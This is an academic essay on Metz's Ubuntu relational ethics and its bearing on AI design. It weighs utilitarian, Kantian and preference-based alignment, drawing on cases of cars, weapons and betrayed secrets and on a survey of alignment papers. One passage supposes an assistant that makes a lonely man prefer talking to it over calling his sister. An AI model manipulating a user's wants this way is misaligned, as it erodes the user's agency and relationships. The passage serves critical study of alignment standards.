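Several principles fail this test. If right acts are simply those that increase well-being, it is hard to explain why a thief does wrong when his victim never notices and other people gain more than she loses. The most common reading of Ubuntu holds that people should develop their own nature as social beings, which is the idea behind acquired personhood. Metz objects with the case of a patient who will die unless she kills someone for his kidney. She can't build relationships if she is dead, so on this reading she seems to have a reason to kill. Adding a ban on violating rights would block that result, but the reading's explanation of ordinary kindness would still be wrong. The basic reason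 to feed a hungry man is that the food will do him good, not that feeding him makes us better people.

Metz drew a better candidate from Desmond Tutu, the Anglican archbishop who chaired the Truth and Reconciliation Commission and called social harmony the greatest good. In Metz's wording, an action is right "just insofar as it produces harmony and reduces discord".

Metz's test can only be as good as the judgments it relies on. Many readers will deny that single or childless people do anything wrong, and for them, explaining this supposed wrong does not count in a theory's favor. Metz allows that strong evidence could overturn a judgment, and he has rejected at least one common belief himself, that schooling and jobs should differ by sex.

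### Identity and solidarity

Harmony in Metz's sense combines shared identity with solidarity. People share an identity when they think of themselves as a "we", enjoy belonging to it, and coordinate what they do. They show solidarity when they pay attention to someone's situation, sympathize, and act to improve it for that person's sake. The members of a village choir share an identity when they talk about "our" concert and rehearse together every week. A woman shows solidarity when she notices that the man next door has stopped going out, asks what is wrong, and cooks for him because she is worried about him.

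Identity and solidarity can each exist without the other. In Metz's example of identity without solidarity, the managers and workers of a phone company all say "we're MTN" and cooperate on its projects, but the workers are not there for the managers' sake. For solidarity without identity, he imagines two strangers in separate rooms who each keep pressing a button that brings the other a meal or some money, though neither knows who is helping them. Anonymously paying a stranger's hospital bill is a similar case.

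Metz thinks solidarity alone is worth more than identity alone. For example, members of the party that enforced apartheid had a strong sense of "we", but outsiders had no duty to strengthen it. He thinks the combination of identity and solidarity is best, because people who care for each other and know that they do have something anonymous benefactors lack. He compares this combination to friendship or love in a broad sense. Its opposites are ill-will and division, in which people define themselves against each other and pursue conflicting ends.

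His later definition brings the two parts closer together. Woodard reports in *Metz on the Common Good and the Relational Theory* that, under this definition, people who identify with others in the full sense coordinate with them for their sake, or for the sake of the relationship. Workers who cooperate only for their wages would no longer count as fully sharing an identity with their managers.

### What "capacity" adds

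One problem with the 2007 principle is that, if right acts are the ones that produce harmony, a town may drive out an unpopular family when doing so would draw everyone else closer together. Farland (2007), in *'African Intuitions' and Moral Theory*, took Metz to mean that people should always promote harmony in the community. Metz discussed consequentialism, the view that only results make acts right, in his reply to critics, *Ubuntu as a Moral Theory* (2007). He had already conceded in his original article that the principle needed limits, and had suggested forbidding people to use division and ill-will as means to harmony.

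In later papers he wrote of respecting harmonious relationships instead of producing them. Then, in *A Relational Moral Theory* (2022), he shifted the object of respect from relationships to people. In the passage Mofolo quotes in *Africanity of Thaddeus Metz's Relational Moral Theory*, an act is right if and only if it shows respect for others because they can take part in harmonious relationships. The unpopular family can relate harmoniously with others even if nobody in town wants to, so the town wrongs them by driving them out, however friendly the remaining residents become.

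The capacity to relate also gives Metz a basis for dignity that nobody has to earn, which theories of acquired personhood lack. For Metz, a capacity belongs to a being's nature rather than its current condition, so the capacity to relate is present in a recluse, a murderer who has abused it, and someone too drunk to hold a conversation. This provides a basis other than reason for Langa's claim that even murderers are entitled to respect.

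The word "respects" matters as much as "capacity" in Metz's theory. Someone promoting promise-keeping might break one promise so that five other people keep theirs, while someone honouring it would keep her own. Metz wants people to honour the capacity to relate. They must not stunt or block it in others, and they should form communal relationships and help others do so. *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory* (2025) adds that one normally may not treat innocent people in a very unfriendly way, even if more friendliness would result. Unfriendly treatment of the guilty can be right. For example, a peacekeeper may shoot men who are trying to kill a woman because of her ethnicity, since they are misusing the capacity that he respects in her. Oyowe (2013) doubted that an earlier version of the theory could support individual human rights. Metz's change from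 relationships to the capacity for them makes such rights easier to support, because each individual has the capacity.

The new principle also gives beings different degrees of moral standing. Those that can identify with others and care for them have full standing. Those that can only receive such treatment, such as cats, have partial standing, and a shrub has none because it has no goals that people could share. Woodard tests this by imagining two beings who could gain or lose equally. One has a natural capacity to act, but circumstances prevent her from ever using it, while the other lacks it altogether. If we can help only one, Metz's theory favours the first. Woodard cannot see why a capacity the first being will never use should make her interests count for more.

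The theory has a similar problem outside thought experiments. Metz thinks that people with severe dementia have a higher standing than animals with the same mental abilities, because human beings can by nature identify with and care for these people more fully. He denies that this is just a preference for our species. But he also says that "nearly all" human persons have full standing, which leaves out a few. Mhlambi complained that the powerful used reason to rank people. Judging people by their capacity for relationship also ranks them, though far more of them come out equal.

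### Whether Metz relies on the metaphysics he disclaims

Metz keeps religion and claims about unseen reality out of his foundations. In 2007 he stipulated that his theory would be secular at its base, and in the book he made secular content a requirement for any satisfactory theory. This leaves out the ancestors, God, and vital force, an invisible energy that many African thinkers believe comes from God and runs through everything. Mofolo points out that African moral life is deeply connected with such beliefs, but defends the omission as a deliberate attempt to build a theory that people outside Africa could also accept.

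Katrin Flikschuh, a political philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks that Metz has not kept metaphysics out of his theory. In *How not to ground an African moral theory* (2025), she starts from his contention that no moral conclusion follows from premises about what exists. On this view, even if all beings share one vital force, it does not follow that they ought to live in harmony. But Metz himself derives people's moral standing from a property they have. Flikschuh counts this as moral metaphysics too, and says it violates the sharp distinction between facts and values that he seemed to accept at first. She asks whether he really objects only to African metaphysics, and suggests that, if so, philosophers should approach African accounts of reality as openly as they do Western ones.

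Metz could use his method to answer the charge of inconsistency. He could propose outright that the capacity to relate has the highest value, then support the proposal by showing how many of our firm judgments it explains. His argument would then start from a value instead of inferring one from the fact that people have the capacity. But a believer in vital force could defend her view in the same way, so Metz would still need a reason to exclude the religious versions before testing them.

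Edwin Etieyibo, a specialist in African philosophy, made a related accusation: that it is cultural imperialism to make African morality "less African" for an international audience. Metz replied in 2025 that every long-standing tradition probably has some moral insight and some gaps, and that he has also urged the West to become less Western. This is a fair defence against the charge that only African morality is asked to change, but it doesn't fully answer Flikschuh's question about equal treatment. The secular requirement does not single out Africa, since it would also exclude a Christian ethic based on the immortal soul. But African ethics would lose more if, as Mofolo says, morality and the unseen world are closely connected there.

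Most of this dispute doesn't affect Metz's conclusions about AI, because he says in his chapter on the subject that any basis for human dignity will do, including vital force.

### Why a utilitarian machine is attractive

That chapter, in Okyere-Manu's collection, concerns machines that learn as they work, such as self-driving cars, nursing robots, automated weapons and mining devices. Metz treats them as tools, so if a car does not stop for pedestrians, the fault lies with whoever put it on the road and knew, or should have known, how it worked. He thinks most writers on how to program such machines to act morally have given a utilitarian answer.

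Metz explains the appeal of maximizing utility before criticizing it. If well-being is good, any increase in it gives us some reason to act, so choosing less than the best available result looks irrational. Leaving anyone out looks biased, and we rightly condemn officials who give public jobs to their relatives. Governments already weigh costs against benefits for all citizens. Pleasures and preferences vary in strength, so one could in principle assign numbers to them. A computer might then estimate an action's effects on everyone much better than a person could, although Metz notes that some writers think nobody could give a machine enough information about the long run.

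Metz sees some merit even in a utilitarian weapon, although soldiers are supposed to favour their own side. We should want weapons that serve only just causes and give some weight to the lives of enemy soldiers.

Metz argues against act-utilitarianism, the view that each act should have the best expected result. He sets aside rule-utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that would do the most good if generally followed, because it has had less influence on AI and would take extra work to refute. The omission matters because a designer who programs a car chooses a rule for every car that runs the software.

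### The pedestrian and the injured passengers

Metz's first objection is that a utilitarian machine would not respect human dignity, which he defines as a value that is higher than anything else in the world and does not depend on a person's usefulness. Utilitarians count everybody's welfare but give nobody a value of this kind. He borrows a case from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a mob will beat and kill two innocent people unless the sheriff frames and executes one. Utilitarians usually reply that the framing would leave the real criminal free and make the public lose faith in the courts. Metz therefore supposes that there was no crime, that the sheriff can't convince the mob of this in time, and that nobody will ever find out. He still thinks the sheriff would be wrong to frame and execute someone.

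The same reasoning applies to a self-driving car. If it must hit either two pedestrians straight ahead or one on another path, it seems right for it to turn and hit the one, which favours utilitarianism. But suppose the car is carrying two critically injured passengers and can get them to hospital in time only by running over a pedestrian. Running over the pedestrian would again mean that two people live instead of one, but Metz concludes that the pedestrian's right to life forbids it.

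Most readers will agree, and they don't need African premises to do so. A Kantian would agree because the pedestrian is a rational agent, and a Christian might agree because the pedestrian has a soul. Metz accepts this. He describes two African accounts of dignity, one based on vital force and the other on membership in a community, and argues that for this purpose it doesn't matter which is right.

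A utilitarian has a better reply here than in the sheriff's case. If a million cars followed the rule "run over one person if it saves two passengers", and this happened 100 times a year, the rule would save 100 lives on balance. But everyone who crosses a street would have to fear that a car will run them over on purpose, and many would stay at home or demand a ban. This harm could easily outweigh the benefit. Metz could again stipulate that nobody finds out, but software on a million cars is hard to hide. In 2015 American regulators exposed Volkswagen, which had programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and cheat on them. So in practice a sensible utilitarian designer would probably also forbid the car to kill the pedestrian.

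The designer's reason would still be different, and it might not always protect the pedestrian. If the car were a bus with forty injured passengers, the calculation might favour running the pedestrian over, and a utilitarian would have to accept that. Metz's view might be closer to the utilitarian's than it appears. He says a human right holds even when violating it would do "marginally" more good, which leaves open what he would say about an enormous benefit.

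Metz's two car cases also need a distinction that he does not supply. In both, the car kills one person as a side effect of saving two. It uses neither victim as a tool, since it would reach the hospital just as well on an empty road. Philosophers such as Philippa Foot have suggested that we may sometimes redirect an existing danger but may not create a new one. On that view, the first car only redirects a crash that is already happening, while the second starts one. Programmers would need some such distinction to write the rule that Metz wants, and the principle "respect dignity" does not provide it.

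### The weapon and the enslaved people

Metz's next objection concerns group rights. A few African theorists recognize only group rights, but most believe that individuals and groups both have rights, which can conflict. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, adopted in 1981, gives peoples the right to resist domination and rights to natural resources and development.

Metz imagines powerful foreign countries that enslave a small sub-Saharan people and force them to dig minerals for foreign industry. If enough people benefit and few enough suffer, utilitarians may have to permit this and condemn a revolt. They would then have to use an automated weapon to help the slave-owners, whereas Metz thinks it should help the enslaved people regardless of how many people benefit or suffer.

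Suppose 10,000 people are enslaved and each loses 50 units of well-being, or 500,000 in total. If 10 million consumers each gain a tenth of a unit from cheaper phones, they gain a million, so slavery increases total well-being. A utilitarian can answer that slavery must be compared with every other option, and that the foreigners could pay the miners and still get the minerals, which would almost certainly produce more well-being overall. She could also refuse to let tiny benefits to many people outweigh terrible harm to a few, but then she would no longer be adding up well-being in the standard way. Metz can rule out the first answer by supposing that slavery produces more well-being than any other option. That makes the case less like anything a weapons designer will face, but the utilitarian must then accept that slavery would be right or give up part of her theory.

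This case doesn't depend on group rights, because slavery violates the rights of each enslaved person, and anyone who believes in individual rights will side with them. The right of a people to govern itself is also not especially African, since the United Nations put it in the first article of both its 1966 human rights covenants. Metz doesn't need to deny this, because he argues only that group rights exist and leaves open whether they can be reduced to the rights of individuals.

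A less extreme example than slavery would test whether groups have rights of their own. Suppose an education ministry uses software to choose each pupil's language of instruction. The software recommends the national language for every child from a small minority, because people who speak it well earn more, and every family agrees. In two generations nobody speaks the minority language. It is hard to name an individual whose rights the ministry has violated, but someone who agrees with the African Union's 2006 cultural charter that minorities have a right to their cultures can say that the ministry has wronged the minority as a whole. The premise Metz calls African makes a difference in this case, and it is much more controversial than the claim that slavery is wrong.

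A weapon that decided for itself which side was oppressed could also easily be wrong, since every army claims to be resisting an aggressor. The example is more convincing as a judgment about whom an engineer should agree to arm.

### The mother who gives away the food

Metz's last objection is that utilitarianism sometimes forbids self-sacrifice, though it has a reputation for demanding too much of it. In his first example, a hungry mother and son have one portion of food. She would get slightly more nourishment and pleasure from it than he would, so the utilitarian rule requires her to eat it herself. Surely, Metz says, she may give it to her son. In his second example, a vicious dog is chasing you and a young woman you don't know. Metz thinks you may draw the dog towards yourself, even if outrunning her or tripping her would result in the least total fear and pain.

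Metz concludes that people should be able to direct an AI system to put others before themselves. A parent could set a home robot to rescue her sick child first in a fire. An officer could have an automated weapons system give his own life less weight than the lives of two other soldiers, even if saving him instead would leave the world slightly better off.

Metz connects this objection to African ethics through the strong duties to help others that he finds in Gyekye and in the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu. But these duties do not quite justify the mother's choice to feed her son. If she ought to do all she can to meet everyone's needs, as Metz reads Gyekye, and she needs the food slightly more than her son does, then perhaps she ought to eat it. The case requires a weaker principle, that people may give up their own good for someone else's, which Metz traces to two American philosophers,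 Nozick and Michael Slote. Most defenders of rights would easily reach this principle, since people can generally waive their own claims. Metz's own theory fits the case better than Gyekye's, because a mother who feeds her son out of sympathy shows solidarity even when feeding him is inefficient.

A utilitarian would first check that the sums include the mother's satisfaction in giving. If the food is worth 6 units to her and 5 to her son, she should eat it, but if she also gets 2 units of satisfaction from watching him eat, giving it away is worth 7. A utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences would count her wish that he have it directly. Metz can reply that he has already included all of this and that total utility is still higher if she eats the food. The utilitarian would then have to call her gift a small mistake, though one that nobody should blame her for, and many people will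 find even that hard to believe.

This objection does not count against the single-user claim. An assistant that follows its user's preferences would give the son the food as soon as the mother asked. A machine that maximized everyone's well-being would refuse, overruling her for her own good. The sacrifice is acceptable because the mother, who bears the loss, chose it, so a robot that gave away her dinner without asking would be just as objectionable.

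### The unsettled case against Kant

Kantianism has been the main rival to utilitarianism among philosophers who write about moral machines. At the end of the chapter, Metz asks whether his objections also count against Kantian AI, and calls the answer "equivocal". Kantians believe that human dignity gives everyone rights and that people may sacrifice their own happiness to help others, so the cases of the pedestrian and the mother are not objections to their view.

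Metz raises two further questions for Kantians, about group rights and family, and leaves both for future work. Kantians might be unable to explain the rights of a people if these are not just the rights of its members. They usually explain duties to particular individuals by pointing to promises or to benefits received in a cooperative scheme, and Metz suspects that this is not enough to account for what we owe our families. A Kantian designer could accept nearly everything he says against maximizing utility without changing their approach.

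Metz's own theory resembles Kant's. Both give every person a dignity that rests on a capacity and that others must respect instead of weighing it against other goods. For Kant this is the capacity to govern oneself by reason, while for Metz it is the capacity to relate to others. Woodard finds Metz's choice puzzling. He thinks it is easy to see why loving relationships are valuable, but harder to see why the capacity for them should matter more than the relationships themselves. Andanda and Düwell (2024), in *Individualistic Versus Relational Ethics*, object to the contrast between relational African ethics and individualistic Western ethics because they find both elements in every tradition. They would rather build on what the traditions share, such as the Golden Rule and human dignity.

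Metz replies that shared ideas often fail to settle what to do. The Golden Rule is little help when a burden has to fall on somebody. People can agree that doctors should respect a dying patient's dignity and still disagree about euthanasia, depending on whether they think her dignity lies in being alive, in making her own decisions, or in being able to love and be loved. A Kantian who stresses autonomy would give great weight to her considered request to die, while Metz gives more weight to whether she can still love and be loved.

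Metz's theory, Kantianism and utilitarianism often reach the same verdict for different reasons. Wright (2021), in *Ubuntu's Implications for Philosophical Ethics*, summarizes a talk in which Metz compared their views of poverty. All three condemn a society in which the very rich do nothing for people who are poor through no fault of their own. Utilitarians object to the suffering and Kantians to the loss of free choice, while Metz thinks the worst of it is that poor people have nothing to give to others. His reason could affect the design of a welfare system. An agency that cared only about suffering might settle for sending everyone enough food, but one that accepted Metz's reason would also check whether people could still cook for a neighbour or contribute to a funeral. A Kantian could support the second agency's policy, but would have to justify it by people's freedom to pursue their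 own ends.

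## Can preference-based design accommodate relationships?

An engineer could accept all of Metz's objections to maximizing everyone's well-being and still build an assistant that serves its user's preferences within limits that protect other people. There are good arguments for this design, and it isn't obvious that relationships pose a problem for those arguments.

### The case for preferences

A preference, in the technical sense, is only a ranking, and people can rank anything, including what happens to others. Suppose a woman can spend Saturday at her market stall, which is worth 8 to her, or help her brother move house, which is worth 2 to her and 9 to him. If she ignores his interests, she goes to the stall. If she gives his gain a weight of 0.7, helping him is worth 2 + 0.7 × 9 = 8.3, and she helps. She can give a colleague a lower weight than her brother, so the weights can also represent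 how close two people are. Critics accept that preferences can include concern for others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes preference-based design at length, but it describes several models of this kind, including some in which a person's preferences depend on social and moral norms.

Following people's preferences also leaves them in charge of their own lives. If a designer chooses another target, someone has to define a good relationship, and the person who has to live with that definition may disagree with it. If a widow wants to see less of her late husband's family, an assistant that follows her preferences will help her decline their invitations politely. An assistant with a fixed idea of family harmony might keep urging her to go. The philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, expects preferences to remain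 important partly because the alternatives tend to rely more on experts and so are less democratic.

Developers can also learn preferences from data and check what they have learned. People express preferences whenever they choose, so the data are plentiful. A developer can hold back 1,000 comparisons while training a reward model, then count how many it predicts correctly. If it gets 500 right, it does no better than a coin toss. Such a test would be much harder to build for solidarity, because the judges would first have to agree on what counts as showing it.

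Defenders also argue that rational agents must have orderly preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea will pay a little to swap water for coffee, coffee for tea, and tea for water again. In this example, which philosophers call a money pump, she ends up with the drink she started with and less money.

The economist John Harsanyi extended this style of reasoning to groups in 1955. Suppose that every person's preferences, and the AI system's too, meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions, and that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Suppose also that the system prefers one option to another whenever every person does. Harsanyi proved that the system's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

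U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The weights stay the same whatever the outcome x, and Harsanyi thought they should be equal.

His theorem challenges Metz's view. In Metz's example, a car carries two injured passengers who will live only if it runs over a pedestrian. Suppose the three people care only about surviving, and each has an equal chance of being any one of the three. Each has a two-in-three chance of living if the car drives on and a one-in-three chance if it stops. All three would want it to drive on, so a car that stops goes against a unanimous preference. Metz could reply that people care about more than survival, but then he would be appealing to their preferences. He would do better to say that the pedestrian never agreed to this gamble, and that her right to life doesn't depend on what she would have accepted before she knew who she was.

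### What 94 papers assume about values

Critics say that AI researchers take preferences for granted and rarely defend relying on them. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how far that is true. They started from four papers, published between 2017 and 2022 and each cited more than 1,000 times, that helped establish the practice of training AI systems on human comparisons. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite those four, ranked them by citations, and dropped those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two co-authors from a group of five scored each paper on 13 questions, choosing between two answers or "not applicable".

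The table gives their results and two measures of how well the scorers agreed. Raw agreement is the share of cases in which they gave the same answer. Cohen's kappa adjusts for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Question | Result | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define or describe values? | 79% do not | 75% | 0.22 |
| One basic value or several? | Chart only | 54% | 0.22 |
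| Are values measurable? | 90% treat them so | 89% | 0.54 |
| Preferences or principles? | 82% preferences, 9% principles | 86% | 0.47 |
| Abstract or concrete approach? | Chart only | 81% | 0.38 |
| Individual or collective values? | Mostly individual | 61% | 0.03 |
| Static or changing values? | 53% static | 51% | 0.13 |
| "Thin" or "thick" account (calculation, or description in social context)? | 66% thin, 3% thick | 53% | 0.24 |
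| Can values emerge in AI by themselves? | A few papers suggest so | 69% | 0.35 |
| Should AI follow human values? | Chart only | 57% | 0.09 |
| Whose values? | 91% name no group | 80% | 0.30 |
| How many human raters? | 29 papers give a number | 64% | 0.06 |
| Does the paper use utility maximization? | 87% do | 84% | 0.37 |

The best-supported findings are that these papers treat values as measurable, use preferences in place of values, and maximize some kind of utility. The finding that researchers look for values in individuals and not in groups matters most to Ubuntu's defenders, but it has the lowest kappa in the table. Kappa can be misleadingly low when scorers give nearly every paper the same answer, but here they also disagreed in about two out of five cases.

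Some of Smart and colleagues' numbers are inconsistent. They put average agreement at around 85 percent, but the fifteen figures they list average about 70. They also report that 77 percent of the papers with human raters don't say how many raters they had. The 29 papers that do say would then be the other 23 percent, which would mean 126 papers had human raters, but the sample contains only 94 papers.

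The sampling matters more than these slips, because a survey that begins with the founding papers of preference training will find a lot of preferences. Smart and colleagues call the 87 percent figure unsurprising, since maximizing a score is part of the standard training method. Their survey describes one influential technical tradition up to 2024. It doesn't cover what companies do with their products, and Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, observe that developers have since moved towards writing down values in plain language.

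One of the six co-authors also has a stake in the result. Abeba Birhane had been arguing since 2019 for a shift "from rational to relational", and the survey supports the complaint that the field neglects relational approaches. The team chose the papers, wrote the questions and did the scoring, and they openly prefer thick accounts of value, though three of them work in the industry, at Google Research or Google DeepMind. The papers are public, so scorers with no position in the debate could repeat the exercise.

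Of the three claims about the rational individual, the survey gives good evidence that this tradition relies on the maximizing claim, at least as a training method. It contains no question about the reasoner claim. Its results point away from what critics usually say about the single-user claim, because a system that learns from the pooled choices of unnamed raters does not serve any particular user.

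Smart and colleagues also found a trend among some researchers of replacing human raters with AI models or simulated people, because humans are slow, expensive and inconsistent. A developer who does this can no longer defend preference-based methods by saying that they respect people's own judgment.

### Preferences as evidence of something else

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide the dominant outlook, which they call "preferentist", into four theses and argue against all of them. The first is that people act roughly as if they were maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences. The second is that rational agents, including AI systems, ought to maximize expected utility. The third is that a system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and the fourth is that a system that serves many should satisfy their preferences taken together.

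One of their complaints is that a ranking leaves out a person's reasons. Edelman and colleagues, among them Zhi-Xuan, later illustrated this with the example of a woman who puts career before relationships. Her ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. An assistant with only the ranking would help her the same way in both cases, although a friend would want to know which it was.

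Some options can't be ranked against each other. Wang discusses a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces against the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. He found neither option better, but they weren't equal either, because a slightly more useful post in the army would not have settled the matter. Numerical scores can't represent this, because if both options score 50 and one rises to 51, it becomes the better option. Choices between people who need us often take this form, which seriously limits any attempt to put relationships into a utility function.

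Someone with gaps in her ranking can avoid being exploited by refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up. Suppose she ranks neither of two holidays, in Lisbon and Barcelona, above the other. She might swap Lisbon for Barcelona, but she would then refuse to swap Barcelona for Lisbon with a worse hotel, which would leave her with less than she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that rationality doesn't require a complete ranking. The argument against circular preferences still stands, but Harsanyi's theorem assumes complete rankings, so it loses much of its force.

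Wang suggests a repair that keeps numerical scores. A designer could give a system several scoring rules, each with different but reasonable weights on the goals. In the case of the brother who is moving house, weights of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on his gain make helping worth 6.5, 8.3 and 10.1, against 8 for the stall. Helping scores lower than the stall under the first rule and higher under the other two, so the system would classify the choice as hard and could leave it to the woman. Wang has not tested the idea and warns that it would probably be slower and more expensive than a single rule.

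Preferences also change, and an AI system may cause the change. An assistant could make a lonely man prefer talking to it over calling his sister, then satisfy that preference perfectly. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard of satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. A defender of this standard can appeal to what the man would prefer if he were better informed. That helps if he is mistaken about the facts, but not if his wants have changed without any mistake. Someone then has to decide which changes are acceptable, and a ranking of preferences can't settle that.

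Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that adding up preferences gives the right result. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that produces copyrighted short stories. Adding up their answers favours the chatbot, but the stories' writers may deserve a veto.

However, they also concede that when raters follow instructions to pick the more helpful, truthful or harmless answer, their choices are evidence of how well each answer meets a standard, not of what the raters want for themselves. Calling these choices "preferences" hides this, and it also hides that a developer could ask raters which answer shows more care for the absent sister and train on their choices with exactly the same method. The survey's 82 percent is therefore weaker evidence about what AI serves than it seems, because developers can train on preferences without aiming to satisfy them.

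Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with standards suited to its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should help people make hard choices without pretending to know the best option, respect their deeper values as well as their immediate requests, and refuse to harm others. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards. This is a form of contractualism, the view that moral rules are the ones people could fairly agree to.

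Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal leaves room for relationships but doesn't require the kind Metz values. They see it as an advantage that the agreement can work among largely self-interested parties, who keep to it because they benefit. Metz would say that such parties lack solidarity, like the managers and workers who cooperate only for their own sakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention a richer kind of agreement, in which the parties recognize each other as reasonable persons and owe each other a justification. That is closer to Ubuntu, though they take it from the American philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon.

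Later writers have criticized the remedy more than the diagnosis. Wang replies that standards for a role can conflict just as preferences can. For example, a good teacher should be honest and encouraging, but some essays make it hard to be both. *Position* (2026) calls for aligning AI to people's aspirations and not their flaws. It also rejects preference matching, but objects that negotiators may hold bad values, which a fair procedure would then endorse. It proposes a minimum standard that nobody's preferences can override. Any community that decides by consensus could likewise endorse its members' bad values.

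Wang also cautions both sides that the theory of maximizing agents may not describe chatbots directly, since a language model produces likely text and does not weigh real options against its own goals. Training maximizes a score, but the trained model doesn't necessarily maximize anything.

### Betraying one friend to gain two

Suppose a designer agrees that relationships matter and builds an agent that tries to bring about as many harmonious relationships as possible. Imagine that a person, Nomsa, reasons this way. She has five friends, and one of them, Palesa, has told her a secret. If Nomsa shares it, two colleagues will become her friends, but Palesa will never speak to her again. Keeping the secret leaves her with five friendships and telling it gives her 5 − 1 + 2 = 6, so she tells it. If each colleague would become a friend only with probability p, telling would give her an expected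 4 + 2p friendships, which is still more than 5 whenever p is above one half.

More careful accounting helps up to a point. If two of her other friends hear what she did and leave, she ends up with four friendships and should have kept quiet. She might also count an old friendship as worth three new ones, so that only four or more new friends would outweigh the loss of Palesa. But however many new friendships she counts an old one as worth, if the number is finite, she will betray Palesa to gain enough new friends. One may also doubt that someone who would trade Palesa for two colleagues was ever her friend in Metz's sense, because solidarity means helping Palesa for Palesa's sake.

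Metz's agent keeps the secret whatever the count, because she honours Palesa's capacity for communal relationship rather than trying to maximise friendliness. She could still warn a neighbour if Palesa had confided a plan to poison him.

### Writing the duty into the goal

A defender of utility functions can answer that Nomsa was using the wrong one. Her function could instead be u = F − 100B, where F is the number of friendships and B is the number of betrayals she commits. Keeping the secret then scores 5, and telling it scores 6 − 100 = −94. Philosophers call this move consequentializing, which means redescribing a duty as a goal for the agent to maximize.

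The goal has to be agent-relative, so that each agent has a different one. If B counted everyone's betrayals, Nomsa would betray Palesa whenever this stopped two other people from betraying their friends, since −100 is better than −200. So B must count only Nomsa's own betrayals, and only those she commits now. Otherwise she would betray Palesa today to keep herself from betraying two friends next year. With both adjustments, the formula matches Metz's verdict in each of these cases.

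This answers critics who say that a maximizing machine can't be loyal to anyone. But it proves little because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, one can describe almost any behaviour as maximizing utility, even that of an "agent" that does nothing. If a utility function can represent Metz's theory, utilitarianism and total inactivity, then its ability to represent Metz's theory is no evidence that morality consists in maximizing. The move also gives up much of utilitarianism's appeal, which was a single impartial goal that everyone could share, since Nomsa's goal is that Nomsa not betray her friends, and nobody else has that goal.

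The penalty of 100 is also a problem, because enough new friends can outweigh it. With 102 on offer, telling the secret scores 5 − 1 + 102 − 100 = 6, and Nomsa tells it. If the designer made the penalty infinite, even a one-in-a-million chance of letting something slip would outweigh every benefit, and Nomsa could never mention Palesa to anyone. An absolute ban also violates continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which implies that a small enough risk of a terrible outcome is worth taking for some gain. So no ordinary utility function can contain an absolute duty. Metz faces the same difficulty, because he also needs to say how much risk of betrayal a loyal friend may run. A designer who uses a utility function at least has to choose a figure.

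Engineers face a practical version of the problem. In the usual training setup, a system's reward at each step depends only on the current situation and action. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that such rewards can't easily express the desire to keep a promise, since whether an act breaks a promise depends on what happened earlier. The description of the current situation would have to include the fact that Palesa spoke in confidence, so someone would need to have foreseen that this would matter.

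The formula also gives the wrong reason for keeping a friend's secret. Nomsa should keep quiet for Palesa's sake, but in the formula she does so to avoid a mark against her own record. Edelman and colleagues make a similar complaint about models of everyday norms. When people applaud a performance, they are expressing appreciation, and neither an internal reward for clapping nor a hidden benefit to the clapper explains what clapping means.

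The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen had raised a related problem in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", which distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If hearing that someone is being tortured makes you miserable, and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy, and stopping it makes you better off. If it doesn't make you miserable, but you act to stop it because you think torture is wrong, even though doing so leaves you worse off, you act from commitment. (Metz uses "sympathy" more loosely, and solidarity in his sense could include both.) A weight on another person's welfare can represent sympathy well. Commitment is harder to represent this way, because the person chooses something she expects to leave her worse off than she could have been.

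If a person "prefers" whatever she chooses, even when she acts out of duty, her preferences no longer show what is good for her. Suppose a woman pays her nephew's school fees every term out of duty and goes without new shoes. An assistant that infers welfare from choices would conclude that paying the fees is her favourite way to spend money, and it might never look for a scholarship to cover them.

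The confusion gets worse when a system adds up many people's preferences. Suppose a child has three relatives who each put a weight of 0.5 on her welfare. One extra unit of welfare for her then adds 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 to the total, while the same unit for a child with no such relatives adds 1. Counting people's concern for others therefore gives more weight to those with more people who care about them, while leaving it out treats people equally but discards the relationships the weights were supposed to capture.

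### Reasoning as "we"

Altruistic weights don't explain one kind of cooperation, which appears in a simple game that game theorists call Hi-Lo. Two players each choose High or Low without communicating. If both choose High, each gets 10. If both choose Low, each gets 1. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Both players should obviously choose High.

Standard theory has trouble explaining why. An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. Both players choosing High is an equilibrium, but so is both choosing Low, because a player who switches alone to High gets 0 instead of 1. So if you expect the other player to choose Low, your best reply is Low.

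If each player also cares about the other, with a weight of w on the other's winnings, both High is worth 10 + 10w to each, both Low is worth 1 + w, and a mismatch is still worth nothing. At w = 1, where each cares about the other as much as about themselves, the values are 20, 2 and 0. Caring multiplies all the payoffs by the same amount, so both equilibria remain.

Beliefs about the other player can give you a reason to choose High, even though caring about them does not. If you think the other player will choose High with probability p, High is worth 10p to you and Low is worth 1 − p, so High is better whenever p is greater than 1/11, or about 9 percent. Someone who thinks the other player is tossing a coin compares 5 with 0.5 and picks High. So two individual reasoners will nearly always both choose High in practice. But the theory doesn't supply a reason for the belief itself. I should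 expect you to choose High if you expect me to, and vice versa, but the same is true of Low.

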